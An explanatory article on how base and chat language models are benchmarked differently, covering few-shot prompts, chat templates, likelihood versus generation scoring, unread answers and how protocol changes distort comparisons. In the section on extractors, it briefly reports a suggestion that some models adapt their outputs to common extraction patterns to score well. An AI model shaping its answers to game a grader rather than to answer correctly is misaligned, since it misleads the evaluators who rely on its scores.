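# Comparing base models with chat models: few-shot prompts, unread answers and the reporting of protocol changes

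## What are base models and chat models, and why are they tested with different prompts?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given the tokens so far, the model computes for every token in its vocabulary the probability that it comes next, and the probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

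P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

To write text, a program picks one token from the distribution (the most probable one, or a random draw), adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text.

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, adjusting its parameters to make the token that actually comes next more probable. The result is a base model, which has been trained to predict the next token but not to follow instructions. A chat model is a base model that has had further training, called post-training, to answer requests in a conversation. Papers also call chat models "instruct" or "instruction-tuned" models. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) describes the typical form of post-training at the time as supervised fine-tuning on pairs of instructions and answers, followed by reinforcement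 learning from human feedback, in which a second model scores the answers as a stand-in for human preferences.

Researchers compare base models with chat models to find out what post-training has changed. It may have added or removed a skill, or only changed how the model answers. But researchers often give the two kinds of model different prompts for the same test, and sometimes use different programs to read their answers.

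### Continuing a text and answering a request

Chat models, like base models, continue a sequence of tokens. This is the central point of Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used library for running open models. Post-training changes which continuations are probable, but not this basic mechanism.

A base model given only the line "Which planet is closest to the Sun?" may not answer it. In the kind of text the model learned from, the next line might be another quiz question, or a forum poster's explanation of why they want to know. An answer is only one plausible continuation, and Lin and colleagues observed base models repeating the question, adding new questions or supplying more context. A chat model has been trained on conversations in which a reply follows a question, so a reply is by far the most likely continuation.

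Lin and colleagues also measured how much the two kinds of model differ, token by token. They had the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2 answer 1,000 queries. At each position, they gave the base model the query and the answer so far, then checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token. That token was the base model's first choice in 77.7% of positions and among its top three in 92.2%. Words of style and caution, such as "However" and "Thank", differed most in rank, and the gap was widest near the start of the answer. Because the base model was given the chat model's preceding words at every step, the 77.7% figure does not show that it would have written the same answer from the question alone. The results do suggest that the two models diverge in the first few tokens, where the text becomes either an answer or something else.

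An evaluator who wants an answer from a base model must therefore write a prompt that an answer would naturally follow, usually by including solved examples.

### From GPT-3's examples to FLAN's instructions

The terms for this practice come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which tested GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, in three settings. The model received a plain-language instruction with no solved examples in the zero-shot setting, one example in the one-shot setting, and as many as would fit into its context window of 2,048 tokens, typically 10 to 100, in the few-shot setting. The examples were added as text before the question, and the model's parameters did not change. The terms still have nearly the same meanings.

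The examples helped GPT-3 much more on some question sets than on others. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, accuracy rose from 64.3% with no example to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. On Natural Questions it doubled, from 14.6% with no example to 23.0% with one and 29.9% with many. Brown and colleagues thought that the questions in Natural Questions, or the distribution they came from, might be less familiar to the model.

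A clearer case is LAMBADA, a test in which the model must predict the last word of a passage. Brown and colleagues point out that a language model has no way to tell that the answer must be a single word that ends the sentence, so it also gives probability to other sensible continuations. They rewrote the items as fill-in-the-blank sentences and put solved examples first. GPT-3's accuracy rose from 76.2% in the zero-shot setting, which used a different layout, to 86.4% in the few-shot setting. With a single example it was only 72.5%, perhaps because one example is too few to establish the pattern. The examples showed GPT-3 the form of the answer, and it is hard to see what they could have taught it about the passages themselves. Brown and colleagues called the zero-shot setting "unfairly hard" in some cases because even a person may not be able to tell from an instruction alone what form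 the answer should take.

Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether examples do more than this. Their term "in-context learning" covers both learning a new task from the prompt and recognising a task from training. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, notes that practitioners often use the term as if it meant only learning a new task.

Zero-shot testing became practical a year later. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a Google base model with 137 billion parameters on more than 60 datasets, which they had rewritten as instructions with ten different wordings for each dataset. To make sure that the resulting model, FLAN, was tested on tasks that were new to it, they grouped the datasets by type of task and kept a whole group out of the training whenever they tested on it. FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20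 of 25 datasets when neither model was given examples, and on 10 datasets even when only GPT-3 was given them.

Instruction tuning did not always improve performance. It made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new kinds of task, and FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven tasks that involve completing a sentence or paragraph. The result on completion tasks would be expected if instruction tuning mainly teaches a model to treat a question as a request, because a model has little need of that lesson when the test is already a text to continue.

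FLAN is also an early case of testing a base model and its tuned version with different prompts. Wei and colleagues tested FLAN with instructions and its base model with the prompts from the GPT-3 work, because the base model was "not suitable for natural instructions". This reason is sensible, but they also called the comparison the "most direct ablation" of instruction tuning, meaning the test that isolates its effect. The comparison does not quite isolate that effect, because the prompt changed along with the training.

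### One question as three strings

The difference between the prompts is easiest to see in the text the model receives. EleutherAI, a non-profit research laboratory, maintains lm-evaluation-harness, an open-source program that many evaluators use to run benchmarks. Its *Prompt Formats* gives the program's standard layout for multiple-choice questions: the word "Question:", the question, four lettered options and the word "Answer:". Here is an invented question in that layout, written as a few-shot completion prompt for a base model. It has only one solved example, to save space, but five would be more usual.

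```
Question: Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis?
A. Oxygen
B. Carbon dioxide
C. Helium
D. Neon
Answer: B

Question: Which planet is closest to the Sun?
A. Venus
B. Earth
C. Mercury
D. Mars
Answer:
```

The prompt ends at the last colon, and after one complete question with its answer letter, the obvious continuation is another letter. The spacing comes from settings that few readers of a benchmark score look at. According to EleutherAI's *Task Configuration Reference*, the program by default puts one space between a question and its answer and a blank line between examples. The default number of examples is zero, so an evaluator who wants examples must set the number unless the task's configuration already does.

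For a chat model the same question goes into a chat template, the set of markers that turns a conversation into the single string of text that the model had in its training. Software stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant) and a text, and the template writes the list out as one string. Templates differ even between close relatives. Hugging Face's *Getting Started with Chat Templates for Text LLMs* prints one conversation for two chat models, Mistral-Instruct and Zephyr, whose developers started from the same base model. Mistral-Instruct's template encloses each user message in a pair of markers and has no marker to open the assistant's reply. Zephyr's puts a marker for the speaker in front of every message. With markers of Zephyr's kind, here in words, the zero-shot prompt is this:

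```
(marker that opens the user's turn)
Question: Which planet is closest to the Sun?
A. Venus
B. Earth
C. Mercury
D. Mars
Answer:(marker that opens the assistant's turn)
```

Without the last marker, Hugging Face warns, a chat model may continue the user's message instead of replying, as a base model would. The whole template can also affect the score. Hugging Face's *Evaluations with Chat Formats* (2024) describes a test of seven chat models with and without their templates on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check, such as writing 450 to 500 words. All seven models scored higher with their templates, and Zephyr's score rose the most, by 39%. IFEval tests how well models follow instructions in chat, though, and the article cautions against expecting the same effect on other benchmarks.

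The third way keeps the examples and presents them as earlier turns of the conversation. The string opens with a user marker and the question about plants, followed by an assistant marker and the letter B, so the solved example appears as a reply the model has already given. A second user marker and the question about planets follow, and the string ends with an assistant marker, after which the model is to reply. EleutherAI's *CLI Reference* shows that lm-evaluation-harness builds the prompt this way by default when the evaluator turns on the chat template. If the evaluator turns off the multi-turn format, all the examples go into a single user turn, so "five-shot with chat template" can mean at least two different strings.

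The program also drops the space before the answer when it applies a chat template. EleutherAI's *Chat Templates* explains that this keeps the space from interfering with the template's own formatting. The base model's answer is therefore a space followed by "C", while the chat model's is "C" alone. Many tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, treat these as two different tokens.

| Place in the string | Few-shot completion prompt | Zero-shot prompt in a chat template | Examples as earlier chat turns |
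|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first question | nothing | marker for the user's turn | marker for the user's turn |
| Between "Answer:" and the example's letter | one space | no example | marker for the assistant's turn, no space |
| Between the example and the real question | blank line | no example | marker for the user's turn |
| After the last "Answer:" | nothing | marker for the assistant's turn | marker for the assistant's turn |
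| Answer that counts as correct | space, then "C" | "C" | "C" |

### Two ways of reading off an answer

An evaluator can get an answer from the model by likelihood scoring or by generation scoring. To see the difference on the question about planets, suppose that after the last "Answer:" a model gives a probability of 0.40 to the word "Mercury", 0.25 to the letter C, 0.10 to B, 0.08 to A and 0.05 to D, with the rest spread over other tokens.

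In likelihood scoring, the program attaches each of the four letters to the prompt in turn and records the probability that the model gives to each. The model writes nothing. The program chooses the letter with the highest probability, here C, and compares it with the key. They match, so the model scores a point. "Mercury" was more probable than any letter, but this doesn't affect the score because the program compares only the four letters. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives a similar example, in which the model's most likely next word is "Zygote" but it still gets the point for ranking the right letter above the other three.

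The options need not be letters. In what *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, calls the cloze formulation, the program scores the text of each answer. A text of several tokens has a probability that is a product of several factors, so long answers start at a disadvantage. One remedy is to add up the logarithms of the factors and divide by the number of tokens. On three datasets Brown and colleagues used another and ranked the options by

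P(answer | question) / P(answer | "Answer:")

The denominator is the probability of the same words when the cue appears without the question. Dividing by it removes the advantage of phrases that are common regardless of the question.

In generation scoring, the model writes a response until it produces a stop sequence (such as a blank line) or reaches a length limit. An answer extractor then searches the text for the final answer, and only what it finds is compared with the key. The extractor may be a language model, but it is often a simple search pattern. EleutherAI's *Filters* gives the example of the words "The answer is" followed by a number. If the model with the made-up probabilities writes its most likely token, "Mercury", an extractor that looks for a letter finds none. The model then scores zero, although it scored a point before with the same prompt and probabilities.

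This is an extraction failure, which means the extractor reads either no answer from a response or a different answer from the one stated. It can happen with chat models too. For example, the reply "Mercury is the closest, so option C is correct" is right, but a pattern that begins with "The answer is" will miss it. The extraction rate is the share of responses in which the extractor finds an answer. To keep this rate high, the harness's layout for generated answers specifies the sentence that the response should end with. An evaluator can also run both a strict and a lenient extractor on the same responses and get two scores.

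The choice of method can change a score considerably. Hugging Face compared three programs that all ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, with five examples in the prompt. LLaMA-65B, a base model from Meta, scored 0.637 when it had to write the letter of its answer and 0.636 when the program compared the probabilities of the four letters. It scored 0.488 when the program compared the probabilities of each letter together with the full text of the answer, the method used in January 2023 by EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness. Falcon-40B scored higher than LLaMA-65B by this last method but lower by the other two. EleutherAI has since changed its program to match the original MMLU method.

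For each of the eight models in the comparison, the scores for writing the letter and for ranking the four letters differ by at most 0.024. So these base models, given five solved examples, seem to have nearly always written a letter when the test called for one. This doesn't show that a base model would do the same without examples.

Evaluators cannot always choose between the two methods. Many companies offer their chat models only through an interface that returns text without token probabilities. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) gives this as the reason its public comparison of models switched to scoring the letters that models write. EleutherAI's program supports likelihood scoring only through interfaces that continue a text, not through those that take a list of chat messages.

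### The usual practice

So these choices tend to go together. A base model commonly gets solved examples and no template, often with likelihood scoring. A chat model gets only the question, in its template, and an extractor pulls the answer from its output. Both setups have good reasons behind them, since base models without examples often give answers that no extractor can parse, and examples can lower a chat model's score. Not all evaluators follow this practice. Stanford CRFM gave all the models it tested the same five examples for each subject, and used the same prompts for all of them except Anthropic's Claude.

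The protocol is everything that determines how a model is tested: the prompt, the examples, the template, the sampling settings, the length limit, the answer extractor and the scoring rule. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a base model scores 60% under its usual protocol and the chat model its developers made from it scores 70% under a different one. The ten-point difference may come from post-training, the prompt or the extractor. Post-training may also have raised the score by more than ten points, with the change of protocol hiding part of the gain. We can't tell from the two scores alone how much of the difference is due to training.

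## Why do base models so often give answers that cannot be read?

Base models are not trained to give one answer in an agreed form and then stop, but answer extractors rely on them doing so. A zero-shot response may therefore contain a correct answer that the extractor doesn't find, or no answer at all, and evaluators commonly mark both as wrong.

### How a response goes unread

In an invented example, a model is asked, "A train has 8 carriages with 40 seats each. How many seats does it have?" If the extractor searches for "The answer is" followed by a number, a model that writes "That makes 320 seats in all" scores zero even though it has solved the problem. A looser pattern would find more answers but also make more mistakes. For example, a pattern that takes the first number in "8 × 40 = 320" would extract 8 instead of 320.

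Other responses contain no answer, so a better extractor would not help. For example, a base model may continue the question as if it were a line on a school worksheet, by writing "How many seats are there in 3 carriages?" and then "How many carriages do 200 passengers need?"

A model can also answer and then keep writing. Post-training teaches a chat model to write a marker at the end of its reply, and the program stops there. A base model has had no such training, and in transcripts an answer is often followed by the other speaker's next question. After "320 seats" it may write a label for a new user turn, a question about the capital of Peru and an answer to that question.

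The clearest example comes from a chat model. In *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct with a plain-text prompt that described a conversation between a user and an assistant. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, then the phrase "The final answer is:" and the answer in a box. One question from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, asked how many hair clips a girl had sold in two months. The model correctly worked out 72 but wrote it under the word "Conclusion", without the required phrase. It then opened a new turn labelled "Human", invented a question about odd functions and solved that as well. The prompt had labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant", so even a stop sequence set to "User:" would have missed the new turn.

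The program that Butt and colleagues used stopped the reasoning when the model wrote the required phrase, or after 512 tokens if it hadn't. At the limit, the program added the phrase and an opening box, and the model filled in the box. In the example about the clips, the box would come after the work on odd functions, so the model would probably fill it with an answer to the wrong question. The extractor would then read that answer instead of the 72 that the model had already given.

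Qwen scored 8.9% on GSM8K when the program always chose its most probable next token. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a chat model of the same size, scored 71.4% with the same prompt. For 95.1% of the questions, at least one of Qwen's 32 random attempts was marked correct, and after reinforcement learning on other mathematics problems its single-attempt score was 84.0%. Butt and colleagues attribute the low starting score to their prompt and the form of the responses it produced. The example supports their explanation, although allowing 32 attempts is a lenient test and the training may have improved the model's mathematics as well as its format.

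A response that doesn't end by itself runs to the length limit. This does no harm if the answer comes early and the extractor takes the first match. *SELECTLLM* (Maurya, Srivatsa and Kochmar, 2024) instead uses the last number or option letter in each response. That rule suits a model that reasons and then concludes, but if the model goes on to invent a second problem, the rule picks up a number from that problem. The limit can also cut off the answer itself, since a prompt that asks for reasoning puts the answer at the end. A model that adds up the seats carriage by carriage may run out of tokens at the sixth carriage, before it reaches the total.

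At the other extreme, the model writes nothing. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) tested whether a model's written reasoning controls its answer by inserting a false step into a solution and having the model continue. When the step firmly asserted a wrong answer to a GSM8K problem, 97.7% of the continuations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were empty, apparently because the model treated the assertion as the end of the solution. Jia and Mu counted them as errors but left the result out of their headline figures, since an empty response isn't evidence that the model used the false step.

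The Qwen and Llama models here are both chat models, so post-training doesn't prevent these failures entirely. It makes them rarer when the prompt resembles the training conversations. A base model has had no such training, so it doesn't get this benefit with any prompt.

### What unread answers do to a score

Let r be the extraction rate, and let a be the accuracy among the answers that the extractor reads. If every unread answer counts as wrong, then

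measured accuracy = r × a

The numbers in this table are invented. The last column gives the score if every unread answer were in fact right.

| Model and prompt | r | a | Measured accuracy | If all unread answers were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, zero-shot | 0.60 | 0.75 | 45.0% | 85.0% |
| Chat model, zero-shot | 0.98 | 0.76 | 74.5% | 76.5% |
| Base model, few-shot | 0.97 | 0.74 | 71.8% | 74.8% |

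With zero-shot prompts, the chat model scores 29.5 points more than the base model. Almost all of this gap comes from r, the share of answers the extractor can read, because the two models are right almost equally often when it does read an answer. Adding solved examples to the prompt cuts the gap to 2.7 points, even though the base model's accuracy on the answers read falls slightly.

The last column follows from a fuller formula. If u is the share of unread responses in which the model had the right answer, then

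actual accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × u

We can't know u without reading the responses, but it must lie between 0 and 1, so the base model's actual zero-shot accuracy is between 45% and 85%. Each model's range is 1 − r wide, which is 40 points for the base model and 2 for the chat model. Because the chat model's whole range lies inside the base model's, the two zero-shot scores don't show which model is better at the task.

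The range also has limits. If a response contains only new questions, it has no answer to mark, so u can only stand for what the model would have answered if it had tried. The formula also assumes that the extractor reads answers correctly. A misread answer still counts towards r and lowers a. Failures like the one in the example from Butt and colleagues can therefore leave the extraction rate near 100% and the score near zero, with a range far too narrow to include the model's real accuracy.

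Dropping the unread responses and reporting a alone would make the models in the table look almost equal, at 75% and 76%. This would be fair if the extractor lost answers at random, but there is little reason to expect that. Suppose that half of 100 questions are easy and half are hard, and that the base model tends to run to the length limit on the hard ones. The extractor reads 48 answers to easy questions, of which 42 are right, and 12 answers to hard questions, of which 3 are right. These counts give the r of 0.60 and the a of 0.75 in the table. If the model would have done as well on the unread questions as on the read ones of the same difficulty, its accuracy on all 100 is about 56%, compared with 75% when the unread responses are dropped and 45% when they are counted as wrong.

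Dropping unread answers can also make a model look worse than it is. A model may answer an easy multiple-choice question in words when the extractor accepts only a letter, and work through the lettered options only on harder questions. The dropped questions are then the easy ones. In both cases, the base model is scored on a subset of questions that depends on how it writes its answers, while the chat model is scored on nearly all of them.

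### How far solved examples repair the problem

Maurya and colleagues tested seven open models from 2023 and early 2024 on GSM8K and the multiple-choice test MMLU, and reported how often the responses contained a readable answer. The non-chat models got five solved examples with the reasoning written out. The chat models got none, because examples distracted them and led to unexpected outputs. More than 95% of the responses from non-chat models contained a readable answer, except those from Llama 2 7B (83%), compared with about 92% for the chat models. So with examples, most of the non-chat models gave readable answers at least as often as the chat models did without them.

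These figures don't show how much the examples improved the extraction rate, because Maurya and colleagues didn't report the rate for the same models without examples. They noted only that the zero-shot prompt worked less well. One of the non-chat models, MetaMath, had also been trained further on mathematics problems, so it is not strictly a base model.

Jia and Mu did test one base model, Gemma-2-9B, with no examples and then with three examples that included reasoning, using 50 questions from each of three sets. The third set, BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Their method needs solutions in numbered steps, so they also counted the responses with at least three steps, and found none when the prompt had no examples. The last column gives the scores of the chat version of the same model on much larger samples.

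| Question set | Base, no examples | Base, three examples | Responses with three or more steps, with examples | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 50% | 76% | 0% | 86.5% |
| MMLU | 16% | 70% | 0% | 74.8% |
| BBH | 8% | 36% | 22% | 57.9% |

The gains in accuracy are 26, 54 and 28 points. (Jia and Mu give the range as 20 to 54 in their text, which doesn't quite match their table.) With only 50 questions in each set, a single score has a margin of error of up to 14 points either way. The remaining gaps to the chat version on GSM8K and MMLU could be due to chance, but the gap on BBH is too large for that.

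Jia and Mu do not give the extraction rate, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from more readable answers and how much from better ones. The base model's zero-shot score on MMLU suggests that some answers went unread. It scored 16% (8 out of 50), while guessing among the four options and always giving a readable letter would score about 25% on average. Luck could explain the low score, since guessing would score 16% or less about one time in ten. But unread answers are a more natural explanation, because a model that scores 70% with examples is unlikely to be less accurate than guessing without them.

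The examples made the final answers much more accurate, or at least much easier to score, but the column for steps shows that the numbered steps were still almost entirely missing. Jia and Mu gave up on comparing the base model with its chat version because any difference in how the two models handled a false step might have come from whether they wrote in steps at all.

A suspiciously low score doesn't always come from the format. Jia and Mu measured 38.5% on GSM8K for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model whose public score is about 85%. They tried three prompt formats, including the one its developers recommend, on 100 questions, and the scores stayed between 38% and 44%. They suspect their sampling setting, which always took the most probable token, but they didn't vary it in the test.

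### Search patterns, trained extractors and language models as readers

The choice of extractor affects both r and a. A search pattern, usually written as a regular expression, takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it matches only the answer forms that its author anticipated. *CompassVerifier*, by Liu, Liu and colleagues, points out that evaluators must therefore keep rewriting patterns for new tasks, and that when they use a general language model to read the answers, they must keep rewriting its instructions.

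*xFinder* (2024) trained small language models only to find the final answer in a response, and compared them with the search patterns that existing evaluation programs use. The smallest model, with 500 million parameters, extracted the answer correctly in 93.42% of cases on average, against 74.38% for the patterns of the best existing program in the comparison. That means the patterns failed on about one response in four and the trained model on about one in fifteen. *xFinder* was testing its own tool, so an independent test might find a smaller difference.

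*xFinder* also reports that one chat model, Llama3-8B-Instruct, scored 80.3%, 77.0% or 2.2% on GSM8K, depending on the evaluation program. Such programs can differ in their prompts as well as their extractors, so the scores don't isolate the effect of extraction. But 2.2% can hardly reflect the arithmetic ability of a model that scores about 80% elsewhere. The paper also suggests that some models may adapt their responses to the forms that common extraction patterns match. This would give them an advantage unrelated to their ability to answer the questions, and base models are the least likely to have learned these forms.

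Extractors based on language models can handle more kinds of wording, but they also make mistakes. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of reading multiple-choice answers with human judgement. It found that traditional methods often understate what models can do, and that the errors of extractors based on language models are systematic. One risk is that an extractor that can solve the question itself will supply an answer the response never gave. All eight models in the study were chat models, so the results may not carry over to base models, whose responses stray from the question more often.

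Molfese and colleagues also describe a trade-off. Strict format instructions make answers easier to extract, but models reason better when they can write freely. An evaluator who tightens the format to raise r may therefore lower a. Evaluators have even less choice with base models, which often don't follow such instructions.

Extraction errors can change a finding as well as a score. In Jia and Mu's main experiment, on the chat version of Gemma, a program checked whether each continuation after a false step ended in a wrong answer. Two people independently labelled 500 of the continuations. The program had failed to extract an answer from 46 of these, but the sample deliberately included many difficult cases, so the usual rate is probably lower. In the randomly drawn part of the sample, the program had marked 44% of the BBH continuations as wrong, while the human readers marked only 24%.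 Jia and Mu traced the discrepancy to tasks whose answers are words or option letters. The random part had only 60 continuations across all three question sets, so both percentages are rough, but they suggest that the program had overstated how often a false step led the model to a wrong answer on BBH.

Even when every model is scored with the same extractor, unread answers can lower one model's score far more than another's. A better extractor would then help the first model most. Maurya and colleagues argued that a better extractor would probably leave their findings unchanged because they used the same one for all models. But by their own count, it read 83% of the responses from one model and more than 95% of those from others.

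The same problem arises with reasoning models, which write at length before they answer. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that these models' scores depend heavily on the method used to extract the answer. It proposes running the model again on the question and its own response, with the cue "Answer:", and reading the answer from the short output. Like the solved examples in a base model's prompt, the cue makes a bare answer the likely continuation.

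### Why ranking the options is a different test

Likelihood scoring avoids these problems. The program always gets a choice from the listed options, so no answer goes unread and r is 1. This is very convenient for a base model that rambles, which is one reason the method is so common.

It measures whether the model ranks the right option above the others on the list. A model may manage this without being able to produce the answer, for instance because the other options are implausible. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) supports this reading. The study kept only the questions that a model answered correctly whatever the order of the options, which limited the effect of lucky guesses and of a preference for one position. Even then, the models often treated other options as correct to some extent. The paper suggests that this may help explain why models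 perform differently when choosing an answer than when writing one.

On questions with four options, a model that knows nothing scores about 25% by likelihood scoring, but it can score zero by generation scoring if it writes nothing readable. Likelihood scoring can also put a model at a disadvantage. If the program compares the options immediately after the question, the model cannot write out its reasoning first, which matters most for problems that take several steps.

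Likelihood scoring can also give the same model different scores, because the evaluator must choose which strings to compare. In Hugging Face's comparison of MMLU programs, this choice alone changed LLaMA-65B's score by 15 points. Unread answers cannot explain any of that difference, because both methods being compared rank the options by probability.

If an evaluator ranks options for the base model but reads written answers from the chat model, only the chat model can lose points because the extractor fails to read an answer. Maurya and colleagues found an extraction rate of about 92% for chat models, and at that rate the chat model could lose up to 8 points. The comparison would then understate the effect of post-training, whereas in the invented zero-shot example the unread answers made post-training look far more effective than it was.

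## Do solved examples help base and chat models equally?

In the invented comparison of zero-shot and few-shot prompts, solved examples raised the base model's score from 45.0% to 71.8%, mainly by making its answers readable. A chat model usually writes readable answers already, so it has less to gain. In several experiments, chat models did worse with examples than without them.

### What an example conveys

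Suppose a prompt puts this text before the question about the train: "A bus has 12 rows with 4 seats each. How many seats does it have? 12 × 4 = 48. The answer is 48." The last sentence shows the format of the answer. Pairing the question with an answer shows that the task is to solve problems, not write more of them. The multiplication shows a way to solve the problem. But examples can also skew a model towards certain answers. If the answer to every example were 48, the model might also write 48 for the train. Such a skew helps only if it happens to match the answer key.

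Base models need examples to show them the format and the task more than chat models do, since a chat model can usually infer the task from a bare question. Examples that show a worked method could help either kind of model, but the model does not always adopt the method. In Jia and Mu's test, for instance, the worked examples rarely led the base model to write in numbered steps. *FewMMBench* (Dogan, Kesen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that examples often help through their structure rather than the correctness of their answers.

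Han, Song and colleagues (*In-Context Learning May Not Elicit Trustworthy Reasoning*, 2024) tested the skew with an experiment adapted from child psychology. An infant who has repeatedly found a toy under box A will often look there again, even after watching someone hide it under box B. Han and colleagues reduced multiple-choice questions to two options and compared two kinds of prompt. One had ordinary examples, while in the other the answer to every example was A and the answer to the test question was B. They tested four models on 100 questions from each of four sets.

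The largest effect was for Llama3-8b on MathQA, a set of arithmetic problems. With three examples, the model scored 62% after ordinary examples and 22% after examples whose answers were all A. With 25 examples, the scores were 36% and 6%. The paper's abstract gives this last difference as a drop of 83.3%, which is relative and equals 30 points. Guessing would give 50%, so a model that scores 6% must nearly always be choosing A or giving no readable answer. The 36% is also below chance, which suggests that the repeated A was not the only problem with the long prompts.

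Larger models lost less accuracy. With 25 examples, the average relative drop was 8.7% for the two models with at least 70 billion parameters and 20.8% for the two small ones. Llama3-8b's accuracy still fell when it was asked for an explanation, from 48% without examples to 18% with 25.

Unlike the others, one model, Qwen1.5-7b, improved on MathQA, from 64% to 88% with three examples. Han and colleagues attribute this to a preference for the letter B. When they relabelled the options so that the correct answer was C in the examples and D in the test question, accuracy fell by 11.2% in relative terms. The rise points to a weakness in the design. When the answer to every example is A, the correct answer to the test question is always B, so the comparison mixes the effect of the examples with any preference the model already has for a particular letter.

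Han and colleagues list their models only by family and size, so the results don't show whether base or chat models are more easily skewed by the correct letters in the examples. But if an evaluator gives examples only to the base model, only that model can be skewed this way. Varying the correct letter across the examples reduces the risk, although two examples can't cover all four letters.

### How chat models lose from examples

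Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2025), at Cisco and Yale, present Foundation-Sec-8B, a base model with further next-token training on cybersecurity texts, in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report*. They gave base models five examples to convey the task and the output format. They gave chat models only the question "to avoid inconsistent or verbose completions", which is a concern about extraction failure, since they read the answers with search patterns.

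The choice affects only some of their comparisons. In one test, models must give the code of the software weakness behind a reported vulnerability. Foundation-Sec-8B scored 72.0%, and the Llama base model it was built from scored 63.0%. Both models had five examples, so the prompt cannot explain this nine-point gain. The chat model GPT-4o-mini scored 65.9% without examples. Foundation-Sec-8B's 6.1-point lead over it could come partly from the difference in prompts, especially on a test where every answer is a code in a fixed format.

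Solved examples help some chat models but not others. Dogan and colleagues tested 26 open models that process images as well as text, on multiple-choice questions with two to four options. The instruction-tuned models did well without examples, and gained little or lost accuracy with them. Choosing examples that resembled the question, or adding more of them, brought only limited gains. *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?* (2025) tested models on images from materials science. Sixteen examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy on one group of questions from 52.17% to 73.52%, but Qwen2.5-VL-32B did notably worse with examples than without.

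The position of the examples in the prompt can decide whether they help or harm. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) tested 15 chat models on 2,365 questions from ARC-Easy, a set of four-option school science questions. They used each model's own chat template and scored answers by the likelihood of the option letters. With one wording of the instructions, Llama-3.2-3B scored 88.3% without examples, 78.2% with two examples written into the prompt before the question, and 89.5% with the same two examples presented as earlier turns of the conversation.

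They repeated the test with three other wordings and three other models. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across the four wordings.

| Chat model | No examples | Two examples written before the question | Same examples as earlier chat turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.1–88.3% | 36.6–78.2% | 89.3–89.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 48.9–69.3% | 26.8–40.5% | 71.9–74.1% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 65.3–70.4% | 46.3–59.2% | 72.9–73.6% |
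| Falcon3-3B | 86.0–87.1% | 87.6–88.0% | 87.9–88.2% |

The 36.6% comes from one wording of the instructions. With that wording, moving the examples into earlier turns raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy by more than 50 points. Falcon3-3B's accuracy barely changed under any condition. For the other three models, adding two examples could clearly lower accuracy or raise it, depending on which of the two strings the evaluator's program builds.

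Li and Ni compared only the scores of the option letters, so extraction failure cannot explain the losses. The models scored a wrong letter above the right one. A skew towards the letters in the examples doesn't explain the losses well, because the same letters appear in the earlier turns without causing losses. A more likely cause is that examples inside the user's message look much less like post-training conversations than an earlier question and reply do. Li and Ni did not test this explanation.

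Li and Ni also tested only models with at most 7 billion parameters, and the effects may shrink with size. On ARC-Easy, accuracy varied by 26 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B but only 1.1 points for Qwen2.5-7B across all the wordings, option orders and numbers of examples they tried. All the models were chat models, so the results don't show how examples change the gap between base and chat models.

### Two models under two prompts

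To see how that gap changes, an evaluator needs four scores, one for each model under each prompt. The invented example has three so far. Suppose the chat model scores 70.0% with solved examples.

| | No examples | Solved examples | Effect of the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45.0% | 71.8% | +26.8 |
| Chat model | 74.5% | 70.0% | −4.5 |
| Chat minus base | +29.5 | −1.8 | −31.3 |

The chat model leads by 29.5 points if neither model gets examples, and trails by 1.8 if both do. If each model gets its usual prompt, so that only the base model has examples, the chat model leads by 2.7 points.

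The number in the bottom right corner is the interaction. It measures how much the gap between the models changes when the prompt changes:

interaction = (chat − base, with examples) − (chat − base, without examples) = −1.8 − 29.5 = −31.3

Subtracting along the rows gives the same result, −4.5 − 26.8 = −31.3, so the interaction is also the effect of the examples on the chat model minus their effect on the base model.

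If the interaction were zero, the gap would be the same under both prompts, and an evaluator could reasonably call it the effect of post-training for these prompts. The comparison with the usual prompts could still miss it, because the base model's score would include whatever the examples added. With an interaction of −31.3 points, there is no common gap to find. The 2.7-point lead can be broken down in two ways:

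2.7 = 29.5 − 26.8

2.7 = −1.8 − (−4.5)

On the first line, post-training adds 29.5 points, and the base model recovers 26.8 of them through its examples. On the second, post-training lowers the score by 1.8 points, but the chat model scores 4.5 points higher without examples than with them. Both calculations are correct, but they give opposite signs for the effect of post-training because the first measures it without examples and the second with them. Which of the three comparisons to prefer depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

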